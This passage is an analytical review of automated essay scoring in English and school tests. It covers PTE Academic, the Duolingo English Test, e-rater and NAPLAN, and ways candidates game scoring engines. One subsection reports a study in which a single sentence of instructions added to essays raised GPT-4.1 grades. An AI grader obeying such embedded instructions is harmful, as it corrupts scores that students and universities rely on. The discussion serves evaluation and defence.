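Australia considered the same step but decided against it. Its national test, NAPLAN, includes a writing task for students in years 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the authority that runs the test planned to introduce automated marking. The authority's trial, published in 2015, tested four engines on persuasive essays and found that they agreed with human markers about as well as the markers agreed with one another. Teachers' unions objected, and the one in New South Wales commissioned a review from Les Perelman, the critic of the Hewlett competition, who advised against using the engines.

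By then the authority had retreated to a more cautious plan of full double-scoring, in which a person and a computer would both mark each essay in 2018. Australia's education ministers rejected that plan too, in a decision that became public in January 2018.

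## How do English tests that rely mainly on machine scoring defend their scores?

People take PTE Academic and the Duolingo English Test to show universities, and sometimes immigration authorities, that their English is good enough. Engines do most of the scoring on both tests. Teachers can spot wrong scores on a state school test because they know how their students write, but nobody is in that position with these two tests. Pearson, which owns PTE Academic, and Duolingo, a language-learning company, therefore defend their scores mainly with their own research.

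Pearson's *PTE Academic Test Taker Score Guide* lists typical minimum scores for university courses, such as 51 to 60 out of 90 for an undergraduate degree. Applicants for UK visas take a version called PTE Academic UKVI, and Pearson also sends scores to the immigration authorities of Australia and New Zealand. *Duolingo English Test* (Naismith, Cardwell and colleagues, 2025), the company's technical manual, reports that more than 5,900 academic programmes in over 100 countries accept the test. It also cites a study that matched the test's scores to Canada's official language levels. The study supports using the test in Canadian immigration decisions, but it doesn't show that Canada accepts it.

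### PTE Academic

PTE Academic takes up to two and a quarter hours and reports an overall score and four skill scores, each from 10 to 90. Pearson's *PTE Academic Scoring Information for Teachers and Partners* gives the average weight of each task in the writing score. The last column comes from the score guide:

| Task | Share of the writing score | What a person scores as well as the engine |
|---|---|---|
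| One essay, ideally 200 to 300 words | 31% | Content; development, structure and coherence; general linguistic range |
| Two summaries of texts, each in one sentence | 28% | Content |
| Summary of a recording | 18% | Content |
| Typing out dictated sentences | 23% | Nothing |

Almost a quarter of the writing score comes from a task in which candidates compose nothing.

Pearson's writing engine, the Intelligent Essay Assessor, uses latent semantic analysis, which learns from a large body of text which words and passages are close in meaning. An essay that mentions doctors can therefore resemble one that mentions physicians. In its standard form, the method ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish "teachers should judge machines" from "machines should judge teachers". Pearson claims that the engine evaluates writing as accurately as skilled human markers, but gives no agreement figure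 with the claim. To train its engines, the company collected responses from more than 10,000 people with 126 first languages, and it has experts rate responses to every speaking and writing question.

People also score some responses in live tests. Pearson's *PTE Academic Test Taker Score Guide* (2024) says that people score unusual responses that the engine can't score reliably and review the content of two speaking tasks. The 2025 edition extends the content review to seven tasks, including the essay and the summaries. Pearson's web page for candidates, *PTE Academic scoring*, still described human review of some responses in mid-2026.

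For the essay, this arrangement divides scoring by trait. People help score content and structure, which engines measure least directly, and the engine alone scores grammar. Content and structure are worth up to six points each, and grammar up to two. A check on the overall score can easily miss a weak argument in a fluent essay, but having people help score content should make an accurate content score more likely.

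For one of the speaking tasks, Pearson says that a second person makes the final judgment if the first person and the engine disagree about content. The same rule presumably applies to essays. Pearson's overview of scoring doesn't define a disagreement or make clear whether the first person scores before seeing the engine's score. If the first person can see that score, the experiments on visible marks suggest that they will disagree with it less often, so fewer responses will reach the second person.

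Candidates who doubt their result can ask for rescoring. Two people then separately score every extended response in the test, and a third settles any differences. The new result replaces the old one even if it is lower, whereas Texas uses the new score only if it is higher.

Pearson says that rescoring usually changes little, and attributes the rare large changes to small differences between raters that add up across the test. But random differences mostly cancel out. In the earlier error model, the average gap between an engine and a person over 15 responses has a standard deviation of about 0.22 points, compared with 0.85 for a single response. A consistent difference in severity between the engine and the person is therefore a more likely cause of a large change. Pearson could test this explanation by publishing its rescoring results, though candidates who ask for rescoring are not a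 random sample.

### The Duolingo English Test

Candidates take the Duolingo test at home in about an hour and get scores from 10 to 160. They write eight short pieces in less than 19 minutes. They have one minute to describe each of three photographs and 75 seconds to summarize each of two conversations. They then have five minutes to answer a question and three minutes to answer a follow-up that the software bases on their first answer. The last piece is a five-minute writing sample, which Duolingo also sends to the universities that receive the score.

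The engine scores content, coherence, vocabulary and grammar. One grammar feature measures how deeply the parts of a sentence are nested, so a sentence with clauses inside clauses scores well on it even if it is hard to follow.

No person routinely scores the writing in Duolingo's English test. Duolingo's *Official Guide* (2026) says that the engine calculates the scores and human proctors review every test. At least two proctors separately check each session's recording for signs of cheating, and a senior colleague reviews it when necessary. On its blog, Duolingo adds that proctors review answers that AI flags as off-topic or gibberish, which offers some protection when the software flags a good answer by mistake.

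### Agreement and consistency

Duolingo's researchers produced all of the following figures, which Naismith and colleagues report:

| What they compared | Correlation | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Engine and human ratings of writing | .85 | 2,460 test sessions |
| Two human ratings of writing | .87 | Single responses |
| Writing scores from two sittings | .93 | Candidates who took the test twice within a week, 2024–25 |
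| Overall scores from two sittings | .96 | The same group |
| Duolingo and IELTS writing scores | .54 | 1,943 people, 2024 |
| Duolingo and IELTS overall scores | .73 | The same group |
| Duolingo and TOEFL overall scores, TOEFL taken at a test centre | .82 | 183 people, 2022 |
| Duolingo and TOEFL overall scores, TOEFL taken at home | .61 | 145 people, 2022 |

The first two rows are not quite comparable. The researchers averaged the human ratings for each session, which covered one or two responses, before comparing them with the engine's scores. An average is easier to match, as it was in the Hewlett competition. The data also predate the conversation summaries that are now part of the test.

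The two similar figures don't show that the engine scores the same aspects of writing as the raters and gives them the same weight, though Naismith and colleagues conclude that they do. By counting features such as commas, Page's 1960s program produced scores that were hard to tell apart from those of four teachers.

In its 2026 guide for teachers, Duolingo says that the AI agreed with humans "about 85% of the time". This appears to be the correlation of .85 restated as a percentage, but a correlation doesn't measure how often two scores match. The bunching engine in the earlier example had a correlation of .82 and exact agreement of only 60%.

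The figures for repeated sittings are much higher than the .77 that ETS reports for the single GRE essay, partly because candidates write more pieces. If eight equally weighted pieces correlated with one another at about .62, their total would have a reliability of .93. Duolingo also adjusted its figures because people who retake the test tend to be weaker and more alike than the whole group of candidates. The typical error in the overall score is 4.4 points, so someone whose true score is 120 would usually get between about 110 and 130, which Duolingo's conversion table equates with IELTS scores from 6 to 7.

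However, consistency can come from repeating the same mistake. Suppose the engine's error on a single response has a standard deviation of 0.6, and half of its variance comes from a quirk that affects everything a candidate writes, such as overrating that person's fondness for long words. More responses then help much less than they would if the errors were all separate:

| Number of responses | Error in the average if all errors are separate | Error in the average if half the variance recurs |
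|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

In the last column, two sittings of eight responses would correlate at .97 if true scores had a standard deviation of 0.8. Their scores would correlate with the true scores at only .87, because both sittings would contain the same recurring error. A human second scorer who didn't make the same error could reveal it, but another sitting scored by the same engine couldn't.

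### Comparisons with other tests

A comparison with IELTS is more independent because different people judge different writing by the same candidates. Duolingo collected official IELTS reports from people who had taken both tests within 90 days of each other, and paid them or gave them credit towards another Duolingo test. The writing scores correlated at .54, so each explains less than a third of the variation in the other.

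Chance error explains some of the mismatch. If IELTS writing scores had a reliability of .80, assumed here for illustration, removing chance error from both tests would raise the correlation only to about .63. The correlation may also be lower because people's English changed between the tests, or because those who take both are more alike than candidates in general. The rest of the mismatch would reflect differences in the tasks and in which features of writing earn higher scores from the engine and the examiners. A single correlation can't separate these two causes.

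The gap between .82 and .61 for the two kinds of TOEFL is too large to be due to chance alone, even in these small samples. People who took the TOEFL at home may have been more alike in ability, or their scores may have been less trustworthy. The second possibility would also matter to Duolingo, whose candidates all take its test outside test centres.

Companies also publish tables that convert their scores into those of other tests, but such a table is weak evidence that two tests measure the same ability. One standard method matches percentiles, so the 70th-percentile score on one test converts to the 70th-percentile score on the other. This method would produce a table even for unrelated measures, such as height and vocabulary.

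Conversion tables can still matter to applicants. Pearson revised its table after research released in July 2025. A PTE score of 65 now corresponds to an IELTS score of 7.0 overall, 7.5 in listening, 6.5 in writing and 6.0 in speaking. By this table, a university that asked for 65 in every skill would require much stronger listening than speaking. Pearson warns that all such predictions contain error and that the two tests don't measure exactly the same thing.

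Duolingo's 2026 table still converts overall scores to the TOEFL's old 0–120 scale. Its research on that link used tests taken in 2022, before ETS redesigned the TOEFL.

### Do the scores predict results at university?

Duolingo's research team compared the average grades of students whom four American universities had admitted with different English tests:

| Test used for admission | Students | Range of average grades across the four universities (out of 4) |
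|---|---|---|
| Duolingo | 541 | 3.48 to 3.72 |
| IELTS | 557 | 3.47 to 3.75 |
| TOEFL | 448 | 3.50 to 3.78 |

The differences were not statistically significant, and Naismith and colleagues conclude that the tests are equally effective at predicting academic success. But similar averages don't show that any of the tests predicts grades. If a university admitted students mainly for their excellent school records, and most applicants spoke English well, students admitted with a nearly worthless English test could earn the same average grades as those admitted with a good one.

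To test whether an English test predicts university performance, researchers would have to compare students' scores on it with their later grades. Any relationship would look weaker than it is, because universities reject applicants with low scores and researchers can't see what grades they would have earned. Grades also depend on much more than English, and even GRE writing scores were only weakly related to them.

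The study does give universities some reassurance that the students they admitted with Duolingo scores were not doing noticeably worse than others. In outside research at a large American university, McGehee and Isbell also found that students admitted with the Duolingo test stayed in good academic standing and got grades comparable to those of their peers. Isbell and colleagues had professors, staff and students rate how easy test takers were to understand and how ready they seemed for academic work. These ratings correlated with Duolingo scores at between .74 and .89. They are useful evidence because the raters were outside the scoring process, but they measure impressions of readiness and not later performance.

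### Criticism of short, automatically scored tasks

Competitors publish many detailed criticisms of these tests. ETS published a comparison of the Duolingo test with the TOEFL of the time, written by Sara Cushing, a linguist at Georgia State University, in *Testing Academic Language Proficiency* (Cushing, 2025). She found that both tests gave evidence of general English ability, but the TOEFL was more academic. Its candidates worked with longer passages and had to combine information from several sources when they wrote or spoke. She argues that Duolingo's commitment to automatic question generation and scoring limits how much academic English its test can cover.

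Cushing compares the content of the tasks, which doesn't show that Duolingo's scores are less accurate. But an engine's scores could match human raters' scores perfectly on one-minute descriptions of photographs and still be weak evidence of whether a candidate can write a long essay from several sources, a skill candidates need at university.

In 2015, Wagner and Kunnan criticised the Duolingo test for having no tasks that required candidates to speak or write in their own words. Duolingo has since added several, and Cushing acknowledges that these address some of the early criticism. Wagner and Kunnan also objected that scoring everything automatically limited what the test could measure, and that objection is still partly valid.

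The TOEFL now faces similar criticism. *Comparing New TOEFL 2026 with Former TOEFL 2023 and IELTS* (Ren and Blackhurst, 2026), published by IELTS, argues that the redesigned TOEFL has moved towards the shorter, less academic tasks used by Pearson and Duolingo. The TOEFL's academic reading passages have shrunk from about 700 words to about 200. Ren and Blackhurst warn that the new test may be easier to coach for, and that old conversion tables could mislead universities.

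They are also sceptical of a task, used in both the new TOEFL and Duolingo, in which candidates fill in the missing halves of words in a short text. They cite research suggesting that people can do this without understanding the passage as a whole. IELTS competes with the tests they criticise, but universities can check much of their criticism against the published sample questions.

### What takes the place of a second scorer?

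Testing companies use several safeguards instead of a blind second score for every whole response, and each detects a different kind of mistake:

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Many short tasks | A chance error on one response | An error that affects everything a candidate writes |
| Sending low-confidence responses to people | Responses unlike the training examples | Errors the engine makes with high confidence |
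| Security review | Impostors, hidden notes, copied answers | An honest answer with the wrong score |
| Human re-rating of a sample | An engine that is too harsh or generous on average | Most individual errors |
| Rescoring on request | One candidate's wrong score | Errors that nobody challenges |

Cambridge has presented its Linguaskill test as a hybrid, in which an engine scores the responses and those with low-confidence scores go to human examiners. The value of this arrangement depends on how well the engine's confidence predicts its errors. In the earlier model, the engine makes large errors on 96 of every 1,000 responses. If the 100 responses with the least confident scores went to examiners, and those were three times as likely as the others to have large errors, examiners would see 24 of the 96. For examiners to see half, the flagged responses would have to be nine times as likely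 to have large errors. By comparison, a person who scored every response separately from the engine would differ from it by more than a point on about 62 of the 96.

IELTS has long relied on trained human examiners to score its writing and speaking. This avoids errors peculiar to a scoring engine, but if only one examiner scores a response, a mistake can go uncorrected unless someone else checks the score.

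Security reviews can decide whether a score counts, but they don't make it more accurate. On PTE Express, a separate Pearson test, candidates get an uncertified score within minutes and a certified one within 48 hours, after experts have reviewed security (Pearson's *PTE Express Score Guide*). Duolingo's software looks for copied text, for writing that a chatbot probably produced, and for typing patterns that suggest someone else took the test. Machine scores depend on these checks because a scoring engine can't identify who wrote a fluent answer.

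Having humans rate a random sample of responses, as ETS does on the TOEFL, is the most direct way to check an engine's average severity. Duolingo's experts meet weekly to review statistics on scores, candidates, people who retake the test, and the difficulty and exposure of questions. They would see a sudden change in average scores, but might not notice that an engine had always been too generous to one group, because nothing would have changed. Fresh human ratings of live responses could reveal such an error, but Naismith and colleagues do not list them among the categories of statistics reviewed.

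A random sample would also have to be large to protect small groups. Duolingo's candidates reported 148 first languages. If speakers of one language made up 1% of candidates, a sample of 1,000 responses would include about ten of theirs, and the average gap between the engine's and the raters' scores for that group would be uncertain by about half a point either way. To check such groups, a company would have to sample extra responses from each.

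Universities could also check Duolingo scores by reading the writing sample that comes with each one. But an admissions officer who already knows the score may be influenced by it, like the examiners who could see a colleague's mark. Reading the sample first would avoid this and take no extra work. A university that recorded its staff's judgments could compare them with the engine's scores, and later with its students' grades.

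## Can test takers write to please the engine, and what stops them?

Candidates who know that an engine will score their essays have a reason to write for it. Engines measure proxies for quality, such as length and word rarity, which a candidate can produce without writing well. People have tried padding, rare words, computer-generated nonsense, memorised templates and instructions aimed at a language model. A human reader stops almost all nonsense but is much less effective against a fluent template.

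### Padding and rare words

Padding exploits the features for organisation and development, which raise the score of an essay with more or longer sections. In an early test of this weakness in its own engine, e-rater, ETS invited students, linguistics professors and its own assessment specialists to write GRE essays that the engine would score too high or too low (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2002, *Stumping E-Rater*). ETS told them how the engine worked, including which cue words it detected.

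According to the summary in Wendler and Bridgeman's collection, 27 people wrote 63 essays, and two trained raters scored them without knowing what each writer intended. The writers succeeded with 26 of the 30 essays meant to score too high, but with only 10 of the 24 meant to score too low. The raters' scores correlated at .82 with each other but at only .42 and .37 with e-rater's. Repeating the same set of paragraphs several times worked especially well, as did repeating one paragraph with a slightly reworded first sentence. ETS then added the repetition flags that send such essays to people. In a 2001 report on the same study, the researchers warned that e-rater might fail as the only scorer in a high-stakes test.

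At least one student found the weakness on his own. *Testing Computerized Writing Exams (expanded)*, from FairTest, a group critical of standardised testing, describes a Virginia student whose eight-paragraph essay opened with one sentence repeated over and over. His school's ETS system gave the essay a 4, the top score.

Test takers can exploit an engine's vocabulary features by using rare words, but a few such words gain them little. Bejar and colleagues (2014) replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and e-rater's score stayed the same on 80% to 90% of the essays. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay and that a determined candidate could memorise more.

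Neural engines can also reward padding. In a study by Ravindran and Choi, pasting a second copy of a response after the first raised a neural engine's scores by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 1 to 6. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, repeated the experiment on a scorer in which GPT-5 models rate features of an answer and a regression turns the ratings into a score from 1 to 5. They made several changes to 545 answers and scored them again:

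| Change to the answer | Average length in words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 |
| Whole answer repeated | 107 | 2.82 |
| Sentence added naming the skill being tested | 62 | 3.09 |
| Scenario restated in other words | 96 | 3.12 |
| Stock sentence added about being respectful and non-judgmental | 66 | 3.28 |

Padding did not raise scores, and repetition lowered them. The stock sentence raised scores a little and reduced their spread, so weak answers probably gained the most.

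Walsh and Ivan work for the company that built the scorer, and the test isn't a writing test. It asks students how they would handle difficult situations, such as a dispute between project leaders. The company designed the scorer to ignore writing quality, and it did. Randomly changing 30% of the characters lowered the average score only to 2.98. A writing test has to score language quality, so its candidates could still try to imitate the kind of language its engine rewards.

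Each engine has to be tested separately for resistance to padding. Higgins and Heilman (2014) tried three tricks on three open-source engines for short answers: adding length, reusing words from the question and inserting general academic words. The engines differed greatly, and the researchers concluded that nobody could predict the differences from the engines' design alone.

### Perelman's nonsense essays

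In 2014 Perelman and three students built the Babel generator, a program that takes one to three keywords and produces an essay of grammatical gibberish. One essay that got the top score includes the phrase "student is both inquisitive and tranquil". The generator exploits almost every feature that engines score by using long, rare words, varied sentences and linking phrases, and by making few of the errors that engines detect. Engines that add up such features don't measure whether the sentences make sense.

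Perelman reports high scores from all four engines the team could use. He paid to submit 38 Babel essays to ETS's practice website for the GRE. E-rater scored them from 4 to 6, with 16 getting a 6. All but two of those 16 had between 950 and 999 words, just under e-rater's limit. He doesn't say how many of the lower-scoring essays were equally long, so this is only weak evidence that length raised the scores. Pearson's engine was not among the four. Perelman says a Pearson executive refused him access to it in 2012 because he wanted to show why it didn't work.

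He built the generator as an experiment, not as a tool for cheating. Education Week (2014) quotes him saying it was meant to show that the engines' grades have nothing to do with human communication. His results support only the narrower conclusion that e-rater could give top scores to meaningless text.

### ETS's detector

Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, studied the problem on a much larger scale. They generated 106,239 Babel essays for 100 prompts from five writing tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5 and raised no warning flags. The 2016 version had new features, including one for coherence, but it gave clearly lower scores on only three of the five tasks.

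One of the other two tasks asked candidates to compare arguments from two sources, and nearly all the nonsense essays still got a 5. Perelman thinks this was probably the TOEFL's integrated task and calls 5 a very high score on a six-point scale. If he is right about the task, the result is worse than he thought, because TOEFL raters used a scale from 0 to 5.

Cahill and colleagues then trained a classifier to separate Babel essays from real ones using e-rater's own features. It sorted all 41,260 test essays correctly. The task was easy because Babel's words were so rare that the two groups' vocabulary values didn't overlap. On 434,656 essays from real tests, it flagged 76 according to the paper's abstract, though the figures in its table add up to 90. Raters had given all but one a 1 or lower, or had marked them as impossible to score.

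The detector's perfect result applies only to text from the generator that supplied its training essays. Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that some nonsense mixed into a reasonable essay could be harder to identify. Perelman calls the detector "a solution in search of a problem" because candidates cannot run the generator in an exam room. But they can learn long words and inflated phrases beforehand, and he expects the detector to miss those.

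ETS also tried a more general measure of how closely the words of an essay are related in meaning. On an opinion task from the English test, real essays averaged .132 and Babel essays .093, with very little overlap. On the task with two sources, the averages were .103 and .093 and the overlap was considerable, so a cut-off strict enough to catch the Babel essays would also have flagged many real ones.

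### Memorised templates

A template is a prepared essay with gaps for the topic. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (2025) explains that templates have features that engines and rubrics reward, including advanced vocabulary, linking phrases, varied sentences and few errors. A search for "PTE templates" finds forums, social media influencers and test-preparation companies that promise high scores.

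Templates are especially effective at lowering an essay's error rate. Suppose a candidate makes 8 errors per 100 words when writing unaided. If 140 words of a 200-word essay are memorised and free of errors, the other 60 contain about five errors, so the rate for the whole essay falls to 2.4 per 100 words. In the invented scoring formula used earlier, that change alone adds about 0.8 points.

Memorised text may also help explain why e-rater scored GRE issue essays from mainland China so much higher than human raters did. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012) suggested this because coaching schools there emphasised memorising long passages, but later ETS research pointed to other causes.

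A rater can recognise a template only after seeing it several times. If 1% of candidates use the same one, a rater who scores 150 essays a day will see it once or twice a day, while software that compares 100,000 essays will find about 1,000 copies. Software can therefore find templates more easily than any one person. Deciding what to penalise is difficult, because teachers also teach honest students phrases such as "on the other hand". Test makers have to judge how much of an essay can be prepared in advance before the score no longer describes the candidate's own writing.

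### Essays written by AI

AI-written essays raise the same problem in a stronger form, because the whole text is fluent and fits the prompt. Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, had ten language models write 200 essays each on two GRE prompts. GRE raters, who didn't know that AI had written any of the essays, scored them from 0 to 6, and so did e-rater:

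| Model | Raters' average | E-rater's average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 1.5 (2024) | 4.78 | 5.08 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3, 8B (2024) | 4.17 | 4.96 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 4.53 | 5.01 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 4.42 | 5.00 | 0.58 |
| Llama, 13B (2023) | 1.82 | 4.04 | 2.22 |

For nine of the ten models, the gap was between 0.3 and 0.8 points. The exception was the original Llama, whose essays mostly got a 1 or 2 from the raters and a 4 or 5 from e-rater. The 2024 models are now well out of date, and raters may score newer models' essays even higher.

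E-rater was too generous, but human raters still scored the best models' essays between "adequate" and "strong" on the GRE rubric. A human reader would therefore give such an essay a lower score than e-rater, but still a good one.

To detect AI use, Zhong and colleagues trained classifiers on the AI essays and on human essays from 2021. The classifiers sorted essays from a known model with 91% to almost 100% accuracy. For GPT-4o, the classifier using e-rater's features caught 98.5% of the AI essays and wrongly flagged about 1% of the human ones. Those figures come from equal numbers of AI and human essays. If ten of every 1,000 candidates submitted AI text, the classifier would catch nearly all ten and wrongly flag about ten others. Zhong and colleagues also expect accuracy to fall when people revise the AI text.

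Supervision keeps chatbots out of the exam room, but ETS publishes all the GRE prompts, so a candidate could memorise an AI-written answer to one. Coursework lacks this supervision, and a survey cited by *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* found that 88% of UK undergraduates had used generative AI in preparing assessed work.

### Text that gives the grader instructions

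A language model receives the testing program's instructions and the candidate's essay as one stream of text, so it can process part of the essay as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Engines such as e-rater don't take written instructions and would measure such text like the rest of the essay.

*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-4.1 scored 100 essays by ninth graders with and without a single added sentence of this kind. The sentence raised scores by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale. Every essay gained at least 2 points, and the largest gain was 16. The test covered only one model and one sentence, and the paper describes it as a small check, not a systematic analysis.

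One suggestion is to tell the model to ignore any commands inside the essay. That should help against crude attempts, but a testing program would have to check it against more sophisticated ones. A human reader will notice such a command at once, unless the candidate has hidden it from view.

### How much a human reader helps

ETS also tells its critics that a person reads the essay. This is a good answer for nonsense essays, because the human and machine scores differ enough to bring in another rater. For essays built from templates, the strength of this safeguard depends on whether the human rater recognises the template.

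Here are three invented essays. When a second rater is needed, that rater agrees with the first, and the program then uses only the human scores. The contributory score weights the human and the machine equally and has a one-point threshold. The check has the GRE's half-point threshold.

| Essay | Deserved score | Rater | Engine | Result with a check score | Result with a contributory score | Result with the engine alone |
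|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Template the rater recognises | 3 | 3 | 4.4 | 3 | 3 | 4.4 |
| Template the rater doesn't recognise | 3 | 4 | 4.4 | 4 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

When the engine's score is used only as a check, a candidate gains almost nothing by fooling the engine alone, because only human scores count toward the result. If an essay fools both the human rater and the engine, as in the last row, their scores don't differ and the check adds no protection. Comparing the two scores can therefore catch only the templates that don't fool human raters.

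The GRE's cap may be slightly looser than this. Perelman quotes a page from ETS's website in March 2020, where ETS told candidates that it averaged the human and e-rater scores if they closely agreed. This suggests that ETS had adopted contributory scoring by then, though its current guide doesn't settle the matter. Perelman objects that e-rater provided half the final score, which is true of the weights, but with a half-point threshold e-rater could move an essay's score by at most a quarter of a point.

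Candidates had more to gain on the older TOEFL, which had a 1.5-point threshold for the opinion essay. In TOEFL Resources' *a few more e rater notes*, a test-preparation coach calculates that memorised text in that essay could add up to 2.25 points to a 30-point writing score without triggering a second human reading. A second reading didn't always remove the gain. Under the rule the coach quotes, the program averaged all three scores unless one differed from the others by more than 1.5 points, so an essay that two raters scored 2 and e-rater scored 3.5 received 2.5.

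When most essays have no human reader, as in Texas, a candidate who fools the engine usually keeps the higher score unless the testing program notices the pattern and rescores the essays. Having people read the essays that the engine scores with low confidence may catch gibberish, but it probably won't catch templated essays. These imitate the high-scoring essays the engine learned from, so the engine is likely to score them with high confidence.

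### Do candidates and schools write differently for a machine?

The trade in PTE templates shows that many candidates prepare formulas for a test scored mostly by machine. ETS also introduced several sets of instructions for the same GRE argument with memorised answers in mind. But neither fact shows that machine scoring caused the memorising. Perelman himself cites a case that Kenneth Bruffee described in 1983, long before e-rater. Human readers of placement essays at Brooklyn College found a whole batch that repeated "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph.

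The difference may be that Brooklyn's readers noticed the pattern immediately, whereas an engine that counts linking words would have given credit for it. Candidates can also try out a formula and see its score on practice websites that run the same engine as the real test. Doing this with human scoring is slow and expensive.

The sources contain more argument than measurement about the effects on schools. Perelman predicts that machine scoring will force teachers to drill word lists and inflated prose, and NCTE cites the worry that students will learn to value surface features over content. Perelman supports his prediction with research on teaching to the test, not on machine scoring specifically. His most concrete example is Criterion, ETS's classroom program, which flags any paragraph with fewer than four sentences. A student who revises until the flag disappears will write longer paragraphs,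 whether or not the argument needs them.
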